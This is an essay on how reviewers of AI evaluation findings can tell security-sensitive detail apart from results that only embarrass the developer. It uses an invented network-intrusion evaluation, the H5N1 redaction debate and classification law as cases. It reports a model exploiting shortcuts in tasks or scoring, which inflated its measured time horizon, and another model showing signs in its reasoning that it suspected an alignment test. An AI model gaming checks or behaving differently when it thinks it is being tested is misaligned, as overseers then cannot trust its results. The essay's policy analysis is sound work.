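# Telling security-sensitive detail from reputationally damaging results in AI evaluation findings

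## What an evaluation produces and who decides what is released

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, usually a large language model. Companies and outside specialists run tests called evaluations, before and after release, to learn how much harm the models could do or help others do. An evaluation finding is anything a test yields, from a one-line conclusion to the raw record of every attempt. Some findings would help a person who wants to cause harm, while others would only make the developer, the company that built the model, look careless. A developer may want to withhold both kinds, and it can call both sensitive.

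*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a think-tank report written with Google's support, gives four main examples of such tests. Dangerous capability assessments test whether a model could enable large-scale harm, such as a chemical weapon or an automated cyberattack. Propensity assessments test for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour in the model itself. Safeguard tests check whether the protections around a model hold under attack. The last kind measures uplift, which is how much a model (or a piece of information) raises someone's chance of causing harm, compared with doing without it.

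Such a test used to resemble a written exam, with a question, an answer and a grade. Models now work through long tasks with software tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the score therefore depends on both the model and the setup around it. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and training that evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability on a task, and it can change a result substantially. OpenAI cites a UK government test of hacking ability in which raising the token limit tenfold improved performance by up to 59% (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at the highest limit tested. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators did not draw out its full ability.

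### Why findings have to pass a review

Evaluators can sometimes produce a report without the developer's involvement. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 on its page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It wrote three of them, all on DeepSeek or Qwen models, with no company involvement, and the other twelve in partnership with the developer.

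What a partnership can buy is depth. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

- **AL1:** evaluators can send the model prompts and read its outputs ("black-box" access), and they get minimal information about how the company built and tested it.
- **AL2:** evaluators see some of the model's internal signals and can train it further on their own data ("grey-box"), with substantial information.
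- **AL3:** evaluators can inspect and alter the model's internal workings ("white-box"), with comprehensive information, which can include the developer's own test reports and transcripts.

More access reduces both false negatives, where tests miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where evaluators overestimate an ability. Time also matters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week.

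Access also gives evaluators information that could leak. An evaluator who can read a model's internal signals may be able to work out parts of its design, and one who spends weeks attacking its safety filters learns how to bypass them. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest measures that other industries already use: testing on the developer's site or through an interface that keeps the model on its servers, rooms for reading documents, escorts, and personnel screening. Hurel and colleagues add "no-export environments", isolated systems meant to stop material from leaving. The most extensive arrangement is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access, as a METR team began to do at Anthropic in October 2026.

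When an evaluator works under these conditions, a release reviewer decides which findings may leave the secure environment and, later, which may be published. The reviewer usually does this by redaction, which means removing a passage before publication, whether or not a mark shows the gap. The reviewer may well be the developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or to veto it, but made no redactions.

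### The layers of one evaluation

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model can break into a small company's computer network without human help. This evaluation and the numbers below are invented.

| Layer | What the invented evaluation yields | What a reader can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | The model can break into small networks on its own, and the developer's safeguards do not reliably stop it | Deciding whether to act |
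| Aggregate score | 21 of 60 tasks completed, or 35% | Comparing models and versions |
| Description of method | Simulated networks, no human help, success when the model reaches a marked file | Judging what the score means |
| Task set | The 60 simulated networks and their solutions | Repeating the test |
| Elicitation settings | Tools, retries and token budget, and the wording that got past the model's refusals | Judging whether a better attempt would score higher |
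| Transcripts | Every command the model issued and its recorded reasoning | Checking that successes and failures were real |
| Facts about the developer's systems | The monitoring software reads only part of the traffic; staff saw a similar result a month before launch | Judging how careful the company is |

The first two rows are aggregate results, which are conclusions, scores or rates that summarise many trials without showing how any one of them was done. Readers can't learn how to break into a network from the 35% figure, and they can't learn much about the model from that figure alone. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, recommends that almost every evaluation report a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. For 21 successes in 60 tasks, the 95% interval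 runs from about 24% to 48%, so a rival model that scored 45% on the same tasks might be no better.

Sampling error is the easier problem. A score can also be wrong because the model did something other than the task, and readers need the material in the lower rows to detect this. OpenAI describes a test in which METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes at a given success rate. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that in some of the apparent successes the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reader who had only the first estimate could not have known that it was about twice as high as it should have been.

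The same document also reports a reassuring result from Apollo Research, another evaluator, which tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately score badly if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the comparison condition. The good behaviour is still evidence, but a reader who knows about these signs will give it less weight.

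The lower layers hold the evidence for the upper ones, along with most of the material that could hurt somebody. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts may contain hazardous information about pathogens, tooling that strengthens a model, or weak points in its safeguards. One of their remedies is to redact sensitive information "that is not core to evaluation results", which requires somebody to judge what is core. Redaction works well for a dangerous aside in a long transcript, but badly when the hazardous passage is the evidence. In the invented evaluation, the wording that got past the model's refusals is both the proof that the safeguards fail and the means of defeating them.

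The Canadian guidance instead starts from a default of maximum transparency, with a short list of exceptions. Evaluators should consider withholding datasets with safety-critical contents, insights from adversarial testing that would help malicious actors, and test sets that could end up in the training data of later models. ISED notes that such exceptions typically concern the design of the evaluation. All three fall in the middle and lower rows of the table, and none covers an unfavourable conclusion or a high score.

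The bottom row is awkward because it combines very different kinds of facts. An attacker might benefit from knowing that the monitoring software reads only part of the traffic. The fact that staff saw a similar result before launch doesn't help an attacker, but it would interest journalists. An evaluator could easily put both facts in one sentence, and a hurried reviewer could just as easily delete the whole sentence.

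### Who wants what

Evaluators want to publish their findings. METR says its purpose is measurement and assessment that let the public, governments and companies make informed decisions, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise centres on publicly reported assessments. Evaluators also want developers to give them access again. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies supply it with model access and tokens, which a developer could withdraw if it disliked a report.

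An evaluator's reputation depends partly on keeping secrets well. In a post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Information about unreleased models, including what they can do and who made them, is at the most restricted end. Staff refer to each such model by an animal codename, and only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model wrote. The policy also warns against confirming that METR has no access to something, since a denial narrows the possibilities. Everything in the table is therefore secret for an unreleased model, and security-sensitive detail has to be separated from reputationally damaging results only when somebody wants to publish.

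A developer wants outsiders to believe its claims about safety, and a report that it could censor at will would do little to convince them. But it also has information to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It does not list embarrassment as a reason, though a company would not be expected to. Evaluators also have material that they would rather a developer did not see. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "privacy problem" for any case where one party needs information that the other wants to keep private.

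*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the mission of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is to give governments an empirical understanding of the safety of these systems. Governments can also receive details that are withheld from the public. ISED separates three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer, who may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. This makes the reviewer's decision somewhat easier, because a passage that is too dangerous to publish can still reach someone able to act on it. But it doesn't help the public find out whether the trusted bodies acted.

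A verdict may not be enough for the public, which includes customers, journalists, voters and scientists. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Rival companies could then copy safety practices that work, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. Her third reason, the most relevant to release, is that if an evaluator investigates a company and reports only a high-level judgment, hardly anyone can tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company could get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra, who worked on such investigations, concedes that limited capacity and redactions for intellectual property prevent perfect transparency.

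The release reviewer mediates between all of these people with very little guidance. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A reviewer can release something dangerous or suppress bad news. In the invented case, the reviewer might release a transcript with the working method still in it, and a stranger could then use that method on a real network. If the reviewer instead removes the sentence saying that the safeguards fail, customers will go on relying on them.

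A reviewer who mainly wants to stay out of trouble will lean towards cutting material. Releasing dangerous detail is a public mistake that nobody can fully undo, and people can often trace it to whoever approved the release. Wrongly suppressing a conclusion usually goes unnoticed, because the customers who would have complained do not know there was anything to complain about.

The developer often knows the most about the danger, but it is badly placed to correct that lean because it gains if unflattering findings stay private. It knows whether its engineers have already repaired a weakness, whether the same flaw exists in other products, and whether a trick that worked on the test version would work on the one people use. The reviewer has to ask, and frequently cannot check the answer. A developer that warns that a paragraph will help attackers may be right, and releasing dangerous detail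 could hurt the developer too. But the reviewer may not be able to tell from the wording whether the warning is sincere or self-serving.

The literature on access does not always separate security-sensitive detail from reputationally damaging results. Charnock and colleagues write, under the heading of security risks, that what evaluators learn by probing safeguards could aid adversaries if it leaked, that evaluators could misuse it, or that it could "cause reputational damage if concerning model behaviours became public". The first two are harms to other people, but the third is a harm to the company and may result from the public learning something true. The passage lists what a company risks by giving evaluators access and does not propose a rule for publication. Hurel and colleagues' table of risks is similarly unclear. For evaluation data and results, they rate the risk of weaponisation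 as low, the risk of helping someone bypass safeguards as medium, and only the risk of accidental exposure as high. They describe that last risk as the exposure of "sensitive findings and methodologies", without saying to whom the findings are sensitive. A reviewer who used either document as a guide could remove almost any unflattering finding on security grounds.

A security-sensitive detail can be defined as information whose release would itself raise the chance or size of harm to third parties. A reputationally damaging result is then a finding whose release harms the developer only because people think less of it or act on that opinion. The difference is clear in principle, but it is less clear whether anyone can state it precisely enough for a reviewer to apply it to a particular sentence when the developer insists that the sentence is dangerous.

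## When a detail is security-sensitive

A passage is security-sensitive if it would help an attacker beyond what they could already find or work out. Its topic and the developer's discomfort with it are therefore poor guides to its danger. An alarming transcript about viruses may add nothing to what is in a textbook, while a dull line about a software setting may supply the detail an attacker was missing.

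### The parts of the claim

A claim that a detail is security-sensitive needs to specify who could misuse it. "Bad actors could misuse this" is too vague, because a bored teenager, a criminal gang and an intelligence service have very different skills. In the invented evaluation of a model that breaks into small companies' networks, a practised gang gains little from the wording that got past the model's refusals because it can already break in, but an unskilled person gains a lot because the model supplies the skill.

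McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how companies report tests of chemical and biological risk. They require a report to state the type of actor, the route to misuse and the AI abilities that would matter. In their example text, they describe a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and assume that laboratory technique is the obstacle. This information is meant to help readers interpret a test, but it also helps a reviewer decide what to release. If technique is the obstacle, a passage that teaches it is much more dangerous than one that describes what the group might want to make.

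Sensitivity also depends on how specific the passage is. That persistent rephrasing sometimes defeats a model's refusals is true of many language models and gives an attacker little help, but an attacker can copy and paste the exact wording of a successful prompt. Hints fall in between because they narrow an attacker's search.

Developers and evaluators often argue about whether a detail is already public. If it is, releasing it again usually adds less danger, but it may still add some, because a report that collects scattered facts and marks the ones that worked saves an attacker time searching.

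Finally, sensitivity depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness. A developer may be able to block the wording of a particular prompt within days. Publishing it then loses most of its danger, if the fix covers the company's other products and rival models don't share the flaw. But nobody can patch a pathogen, or recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work). Some details are therefore sensitive for a few weeks and others indefinitely.

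### Putting numbers on it

These parts fit into a simple comparison:

expected extra harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of people who would see the passage and try to use it, p₀ is the chance that one of them succeeds without the passage, p₁ is the chance with it, and H is the harm from one success. The expected extra harm is N(p₁ − p₀)H, added up across the kinds of actor if there are several. The reviewer withholds the passage if this total is larger than V, the value the passage adds for readers who already have the conclusion.

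V deliberately counts only the benefit a detail adds beyond the conclusion. The public benefits greatly from knowing that a model's safeguards fail, but people can learn this from the conclusion alone. The wording that defeated the safeguards mostly adds a chance for other researchers to check the result.

All the numbers below are invented, and the dollar values are crude stand-ins for harms and benefits that nobody can price exactly.

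| | Elicitation recipe (the wording that got past refusals) | Overall score (35% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try (N) | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of success without it (p₀) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of success with it (p₁) | 7% | 2.01% |
| Harm per success (H) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected extra harm | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Added value to readers (V) | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Decision | Withhold | Publish |

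The score's expected harm is small but not zero, because a high success rate might encourage somebody to choose this model for an attack. The recipe's expected harm is 20 times its value, and the score's value is 150 times its expected harm, so a reviewer could misjudge either the harm or the value by a factor of ten and still reach the same decision on each.

Now suppose the recipe already circulates on an obscure forum, which raises p₀ from 2% to 6%. The extra harm falls to $200,000, which is still too high for the reviewer to publish the recipe. If the developer instead repairs the flaw, and only 5 of the 200 people can find an unrepaired copy, the extra harm from publishing the original recipe falls to $25,000 and the reviewer can publish it.

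Reviewers rarely know N or p₁. The formula is still useful, because anyone who objects to a release has to say which number they dispute. But it becomes unreliable when H is enormous, because the result then depends on differences between tiny probabilities that hardly anyone can tell apart. Suppose that a passage might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is ten deaths if the passage raises the chance of that epidemic by one in 100,000, but a tenth of a death if it raises the chance by one in ten million.

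### Bostrom's information hazards

People who argue for withholding information often call it an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and his *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards by how the information spreads and by the kind of harm it causes. Six of his types are relevant to evaluation findings. The examples in the right-hand column come from the invented evaluation.

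| Type | What creates the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data, such as a weapon blueprint | The wording that got past refusals |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | News that the model can defeat a whole class of defences |
| Attention hazard | Pointing at something already known | A ranking of published attack methods by how well they worked |
| Enemy hazard | An adversary learns something and grows stronger | The monitoring software reads only part of the traffic |
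| Intellectual property hazard | A rival firm obtains a company's know-how | A training method that the evaluator inferred |
| Embarrassment hazard | Other people learn embarrassing facts | Staff saw a similar result a month before launch |

Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is the nuclear bomb. Just showing that something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will try to build it and succeed. For the same reason, a few conclusions are dangerous in themselves, though most are not.

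A detail that is already public can still be an attention hazard. An adversary has countless ways to do harm and has to search for a good one, so drawing attention to the most potent options shortens the search. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression can also attract attention, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A conspicuous redaction in an evaluation report could show an attacker where the valuable material is.

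Bostrom's typology catalogues harms. It was not designed to tell a reviewer what to withhold, and it leaves open how the harms compare with the benefits of information. Bostrom also points out that a hazard depends on whose side one takes. A criminal faces an information hazard when the police learn where he is, and that can be a good thing. The list of hazards includes embarrassment, so a developer can correctly call a paragraph an information hazard without giving a security reason to remove it. The paragraph is security-sensitive only if the harm falls on third parties and releasing the paragraph helps cause it. Data, idea, attention and enemy hazards can all meet that condition, but embarrassment alone cannot.

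### What to print instead

When a dataset is too dangerous to publish, ISED advises evaluators to describe how they built and checked it and to provide enough metadata for readers to judge the results. They may also include synthetic examples (made-up items that resemble the real ones) and share the real dataset with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need.

ISED is stricter about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The public should get only a high-level description that does not let anyone infer the technique. ISED also asks evaluators to analyse what a reader could infer from whatever they share, since several harmless-looking facts may together hint at the technique.

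In its jailbreak advice, ISED tells evaluators to withhold from the public every feature of the metrics, protocol and test sets that "could assist malicious actors". It does not limit this to features that would help those actors do more than they already can. Almost any accurate description of a test could assist somebody a little, so the rule, read literally, would justify removing far more than the causal test would.

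McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, address the different problem of how readers can trust a result when the evidence is too hazardous to publish. Their standard has 28 criteria, and a report normally loses marks for omitting something a criterion requires. It doesn't lose marks for omitting sensitive material if the developer confirms that it gave the material to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and the independent party provides a statement about it for the report.

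They also show how much information can remain after redaction. Each evaluation should include at least one sample question and answer, and the developer may black out major parts as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Their example omits the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the question's structure, the approximate length of several missing passages and the question's difficulty (the 54th percentile of the test). Another example, about attempts to get around safeguards, mentions 47 jailbreaking techniques, two other groups of bypass methods and 240 person-hours of work without describing any of the techniques. Readers can judge from those figures whether the testers tried hard, which is most of what a description of the techniques would have shown.

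The standard lets the developer make the first decision about what to withhold. McCaslin and colleagues do not want to make companies publish information "that they believe could pose meaningful national security risks", and they also exempt proprietary methods and anything otherwise inappropriate to share. Their examples of security risks include detailed help with critical steps of an attack and little-known details about particular pathogens. A company could still stretch the exemption, but it would have to show the withheld passage to an outsider, who might notice that it was embarrassing but not a security risk.

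### The H5N1 papers

Biologists argued over this in 2011 and 2012, with much more at stake. Two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, and the US health department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee, for advice.

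On December 20, 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members explained that they judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefit of full publication. They thought the basic result was worth announcing because nobody had known whether H5N1 could acquire the ability to spread between mammals, and governments could now prepare. The board's chair, Paul Keim, said that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous", according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The board had no legal power over the journals, according to *The Evolution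 of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

Some scientists objected that the details were not new enough to be worth hiding. *H5N1 facts not fear* (2012), a virology blog post, relays the argument that the board's choice looked arbitrary because journals had already published comparable influenza work, including the full genetic sequence of a past pandemic strain. The critics also thought the reported death rate was probably far too high because it left out infected people who had no noticeable illness. In the formula's terms, they thought p₀ was higher and H lower than the board believed.

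The World Health Organization then invited 22 people to Geneva in February 2012, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers. Some observed that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, because the methods were standard. The details were also valuable to laboratories around the world that monitor bird flu for dangerous changes, and no system existed for sharing them confidentially with all of these laboratories. The participants preferred full publication, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public.

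The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority found Fouchier's data "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also expected benefits for disease monitoring and worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information. The six dissenters called the same data "immediately and directly enabling". They thought the altered virus appeared as dangerous as its parent and that existing monitoring was too weak for the expected benefits to arrive soon.

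The health secretary accepted the advice in April, and *Nature* published its paper online on May 2.

Accounts of the reversal differ. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* quotes the board's official explanation that additional information had changed its calculation of risks and benefits, though some concern about misuse remained. Ken Berns, a board member, said more bluntly in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction couldn't work because there was no good international channel for getting the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Both accounts are probably true, and the board's own report calls for such a channel. If Berns is right, though, the vote is weaker evidence that the details were safe, because the board was also choosing between giving them to everyone and keeping them from the laboratories that could use them for protection.

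The 12-to-6 split shows that a good definition may not settle disputes. The board's written standard favoured open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant, near-term risk, or unless the risk was so grave that no benefit could justify it. Eighteen voting members considered the same paper and discussed it with the researchers, but still disagreed about whether it met the standard. They did at least know that their disagreement was largely about a factual question, namely what the altered virus could do.

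Ehrlich, a retired judge who served on the board, recalls in *H5N1* (2014) that secrecy prevented members from correcting leaks and false reports, which damaged the board's credibility. She also argues that an agency should have only a limited part in discussing the release of research it funded, because it has a stake in seeing the work published. An AI developer reviewing an unfavourable finding often has a stake in keeping it unpublished.

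### Announcing a weakness without describing it

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a conclusion and withheld the method, the approach that had failed for bird flu. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exact discovery timelines.

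Redaction suits this case better than it suited H5N1. Laboratories monitoring bird flu needed the details, but a bank or hospital can protect its data without knowing how the attack works. It needs to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US government's versions of these standards, and they are moving their own systems by the first half of 2027. Until most organisations have moved, the method could help an attacker far more than it helps those organisations.

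Anthropic had published attacks before. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The causal test explains the different treatment. Nobody could use the July attacks to steal anything, so publishing them did little harm and let other cryptographers examine them.

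Readers lose that examination in the December case. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify a complete, fast attack by running the code, whereas a subtle speed-up may require a formal proof and an expert to check that it proves the right thing. Without the code or a proof, the public has to trust the companies and the government that the danger is real but not immediate. Vagueness also causes problems of its own. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

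The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser set out her view a day before the statement, which cites her. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and defenders need time. She objects to slowing the research itself, because much of cryptography's strength comes from open attempts to break it and no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that. If she is right, p₀ will rise as other researchers find the same weaknesses, so defenders have to use the time that secrecy gives them.

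The withheld timelines are harder to classify than the methods. An adversary who knew how long the discoveries took could estimate the effort needed to repeat them, which is a plausible security reason for keeping the dates private. But the companies say they reported the weaknesses to the government promptly, and an outsider would need those dates to check that claim.

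## When a result harms only the developer's reputation

Suppose the dates in a finding could not help an attacker but would show that a company had waited months before reporting a weakness. If they were published, the company might lose customers or a government contract, or be sued. A result is reputationally damaging when it does harm in this way, by leading customers, investors, regulators or voters to think less of the developer and act on that opinion.

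Security-sensitive detail does harm by changing what someone can do. An attacker can copy the wording of a jailbreak whatever they think of the company whose model it defeats. A reviewer can therefore ask whether publishing a detail would still hurt anyone if no reader's opinion of the developer changed. In the invented evaluation of a model that breaks into networks, revealing the gap in the monitoring software would still hurt someone, but revealing what staff saw before launch would not.

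A reputational loss is still reputational when it is large. A bad finding could reduce a company's value by billions and hurt its shareholders and staff, but only because buyers and investors had changed their minds about the company. The same is true if a rival quotes the finding in a sales pitch. Bostrom's typology of information hazards includes such losses as an embarrassment hazard, but that classification is not a reason to keep the finding secret.

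### The argument for publishing anyway

The argument that reputational harm is no ground for withholding a finding has four premises:

1. The finding is true, and the report states it fairly.
2. Releasing it would harm the developer only by changing what people believe about the developer.
3. People who deal with a developer, or who bear the risks of its products, are entitled to use true information about it when they make decisions.
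4. Withholding the finding would leave those people to decide on a false or incomplete picture.

If all four hold, the damage to the developer's reputation is not by itself a reason to withhold the finding.

The moral part of the argument is that people choosing a model are entitled to true information about it. A hospital that buys the hypothetical model because it trusts the safeguards is paying for protection it will not get, and the developer has no right to a sale that depends on the hospital not knowing this. The entitlement has limits, because nobody choosing a model needs the name of the engineer who missed the fault. A reviewer can therefore remove the name and keep the description of the fault.

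However, early results may be wrong, and then the argument fails at its first step. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about twice the corrected figure. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, the US health secretary announced that cranberries from two states might contain a weed killer that had caused cancer in laboratory rats, and the warning devastated growers. *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973), a study of such announcements by US agencies, suggests that rules on when and how to publish could ease many of the problems. Evaluators can adopt similar rules by giving the developer a fixed period to check the facts and by labelling preliminary results. The need to check justifies a delay of days or weeks, but not suppressing a result that has survived the check.

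Readers may also draw unfair inferences from a true sentence. "The model broke into 21 of 60 company networks" would alarm anyone who did not know that the networks were simulated. The evaluator should say that they were simulated, and the developer can publish a reply. Some readers will still misunderstand, and the developer will lose some business that it deserved to keep. But if the finding stays private, readers will wrongly believe that the evaluators found no problem, and that mistake will favour the developer that asked for silence.

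Comparisons between companies can mislead because evaluators find more flaws when a developer lets them look closely. Suppose two models have ten serious flaws each. One developer allows a month of white-box access, and evaluators find eight flaws, while the other allows a week of black-box testing, and they find three. A reader who counts flaws will conclude that the more open developer's model is nearly three times as bad. This is a strong objection to ranking models tested under different conditions and a good reason to print the level of access and testing time beside every result, but it is not a reason to keep the eight flaws secret.

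### If developers stop giving access

Developers that fear exposure may refuse to give evaluators any access. Someone can accept all four premises and still raise this objection, because it concerns the findings the public will lose later if evaluators publish an embarrassing one now.

Suppose 100 developers each have one model, 20 of the models have a serious flaw, and evaluators would detect every flaw. If the evaluators publish everything and half the developers refuse to take part, the public learns which of the other 50 models are flawed. If the evaluators instead promise to leave out embarrassing findings, all 100 developers may take part, but every published report will be favourable. A reader of one of those reports should still put the chance of a serious flaw at 20%, the same as before any testing.

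One benefit of the quiet arrangement is that the 20 developers learn about their flaws and may repair them, but outsiders can't tell which developers did.

Refusals can also be informative. Suppose that 16 of the 50 developers that refuse have flawed models, because companies with something to hide are more reluctant. A refusal then raises the estimated chance of a flaw from 20% to 32%, and customers who know about the refusal can take it into account. All of this depends on how many developers would leave, which is uncertain. Anthropic did not use its right to veto METR's review of its risk report, but one company's choice is weak evidence of what others would do.

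### Complaints about accuracy and complaints about embarrassment

A developer that objects to a finding may mean that it is wrong or only that it looks bad, and the two complaints need different responses. If the complaint is about accuracy, the developer identifies the statement, explains the error and points to evidence. The evaluator then checks the evidence and corrects the statement if necessary, which settles the complaint. If the complaint is about embarrassment, the developer will still want the statement removed after any correction.

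In the invented evaluation, the developer might object that the sentence about what staff saw before launch is inaccurate because they were testing an earlier version of the model. If the records confirm this, the sentence should read "staff saw a similar result in an earlier version a month before launch". If the developer then asks the evaluator to delete the corrected sentence, its objection is no longer about accuracy.

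Many real complaints will be vaguer, such as that a paragraph "lacks context" or is "alarmist". The evaluator can ask what context is missing and add it instead of deleting the paragraph. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also soften an unflattering claim before anyone complains, so a report that draws no objections may still be unfair.

### The ban on classifying to avoid embarrassment

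American law makes a similar distinction for government secrets. Section 1.7 of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets rules for classifying national security information, forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". It also forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to restrain competition. The White House's 1982 classification order had nearly identical wording.

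The words "in order to" make this a rule about motive. An official may classify a document that is both dangerous and embarrassing, if the danger is the reason. The ban would be hard to enforce on its own, because hardly anyone records that they are hiding a document out of embarrassment. Other sections of the order therefore require reasons that others can check. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and the information must belong to one of eight listed categories. The document must carry a concise reason for its classification and markings that show which portions are classified. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified. People with authorised access may challenge a classification before an impartial official or panel, and the order forbids retribution against them.

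The order also affects which records the public can obtain. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, with exceptions. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, the exception for classified records applies only if they are "in fact properly classified" under the order, so a requester can argue that a particular record was not properly classified.

These rules have not prevented a great deal of unnecessary secrecy. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Abu Zubaydah* (2022), cited estimates by former executive branch officials that 50% to 90% of classified material did not need to be classified. The government apparently once classified a memo between two members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff about how many documents were being classified needlessly. The estimates are rough and cover every cause of overclassification, including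 caution, so they do not measure how often the motive is to avoid embarrassment.

### Embarrassing publicity and company information

Freedom-of-information cases about private companies are closer to the release reviewer's problem. The Act's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Under the 1974 *National Parks* test, information that a company had to supply was confidential only if disclosure was likely to substantially harm the company's competitive position or impair the government's ability to get necessary information in the future.

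The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, said in a footnote to *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983) that embarrassment did not count as competitive harm, and it applied that position fully in *United Technologies Corporation v. United States Department of Defense* (2010). In the later case, two Connecticut reporters had asked for military inspectors' criticisms of quality control at Sikorsky, which makes Black Hawk helicopters, and at Pratt & Whitney, which makes aircraft engines. The companies sued to stop the release, arguing that rivals would show the documents to foreign customers, who would overreact because they did not know how exacting American inspectors were.

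The court answered that Exemption 4 "does not guard against mere embarrassment in the marketplace or reputational injury". Competitive harm had to come from rivals using a company's proprietary information, and a rival who shows customers a bad inspection report is not doing that. The court did not need to decide whether customers would overreact, because neither fair nor unfair inferences justified secrecy.

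Sikorsky and Pratt & Whitney won the appeal anyway. The same documents seemed to reveal the location of particular parts and the timing and criteria of internal inspections, which rivals could use in their own factories. The court sent the case back because the Defense Department had not explained why releasing those details would be harmless. A document can both embarrass a company and contain a genuine secret, so recognising the embarrassment does not disprove the company's other objections.

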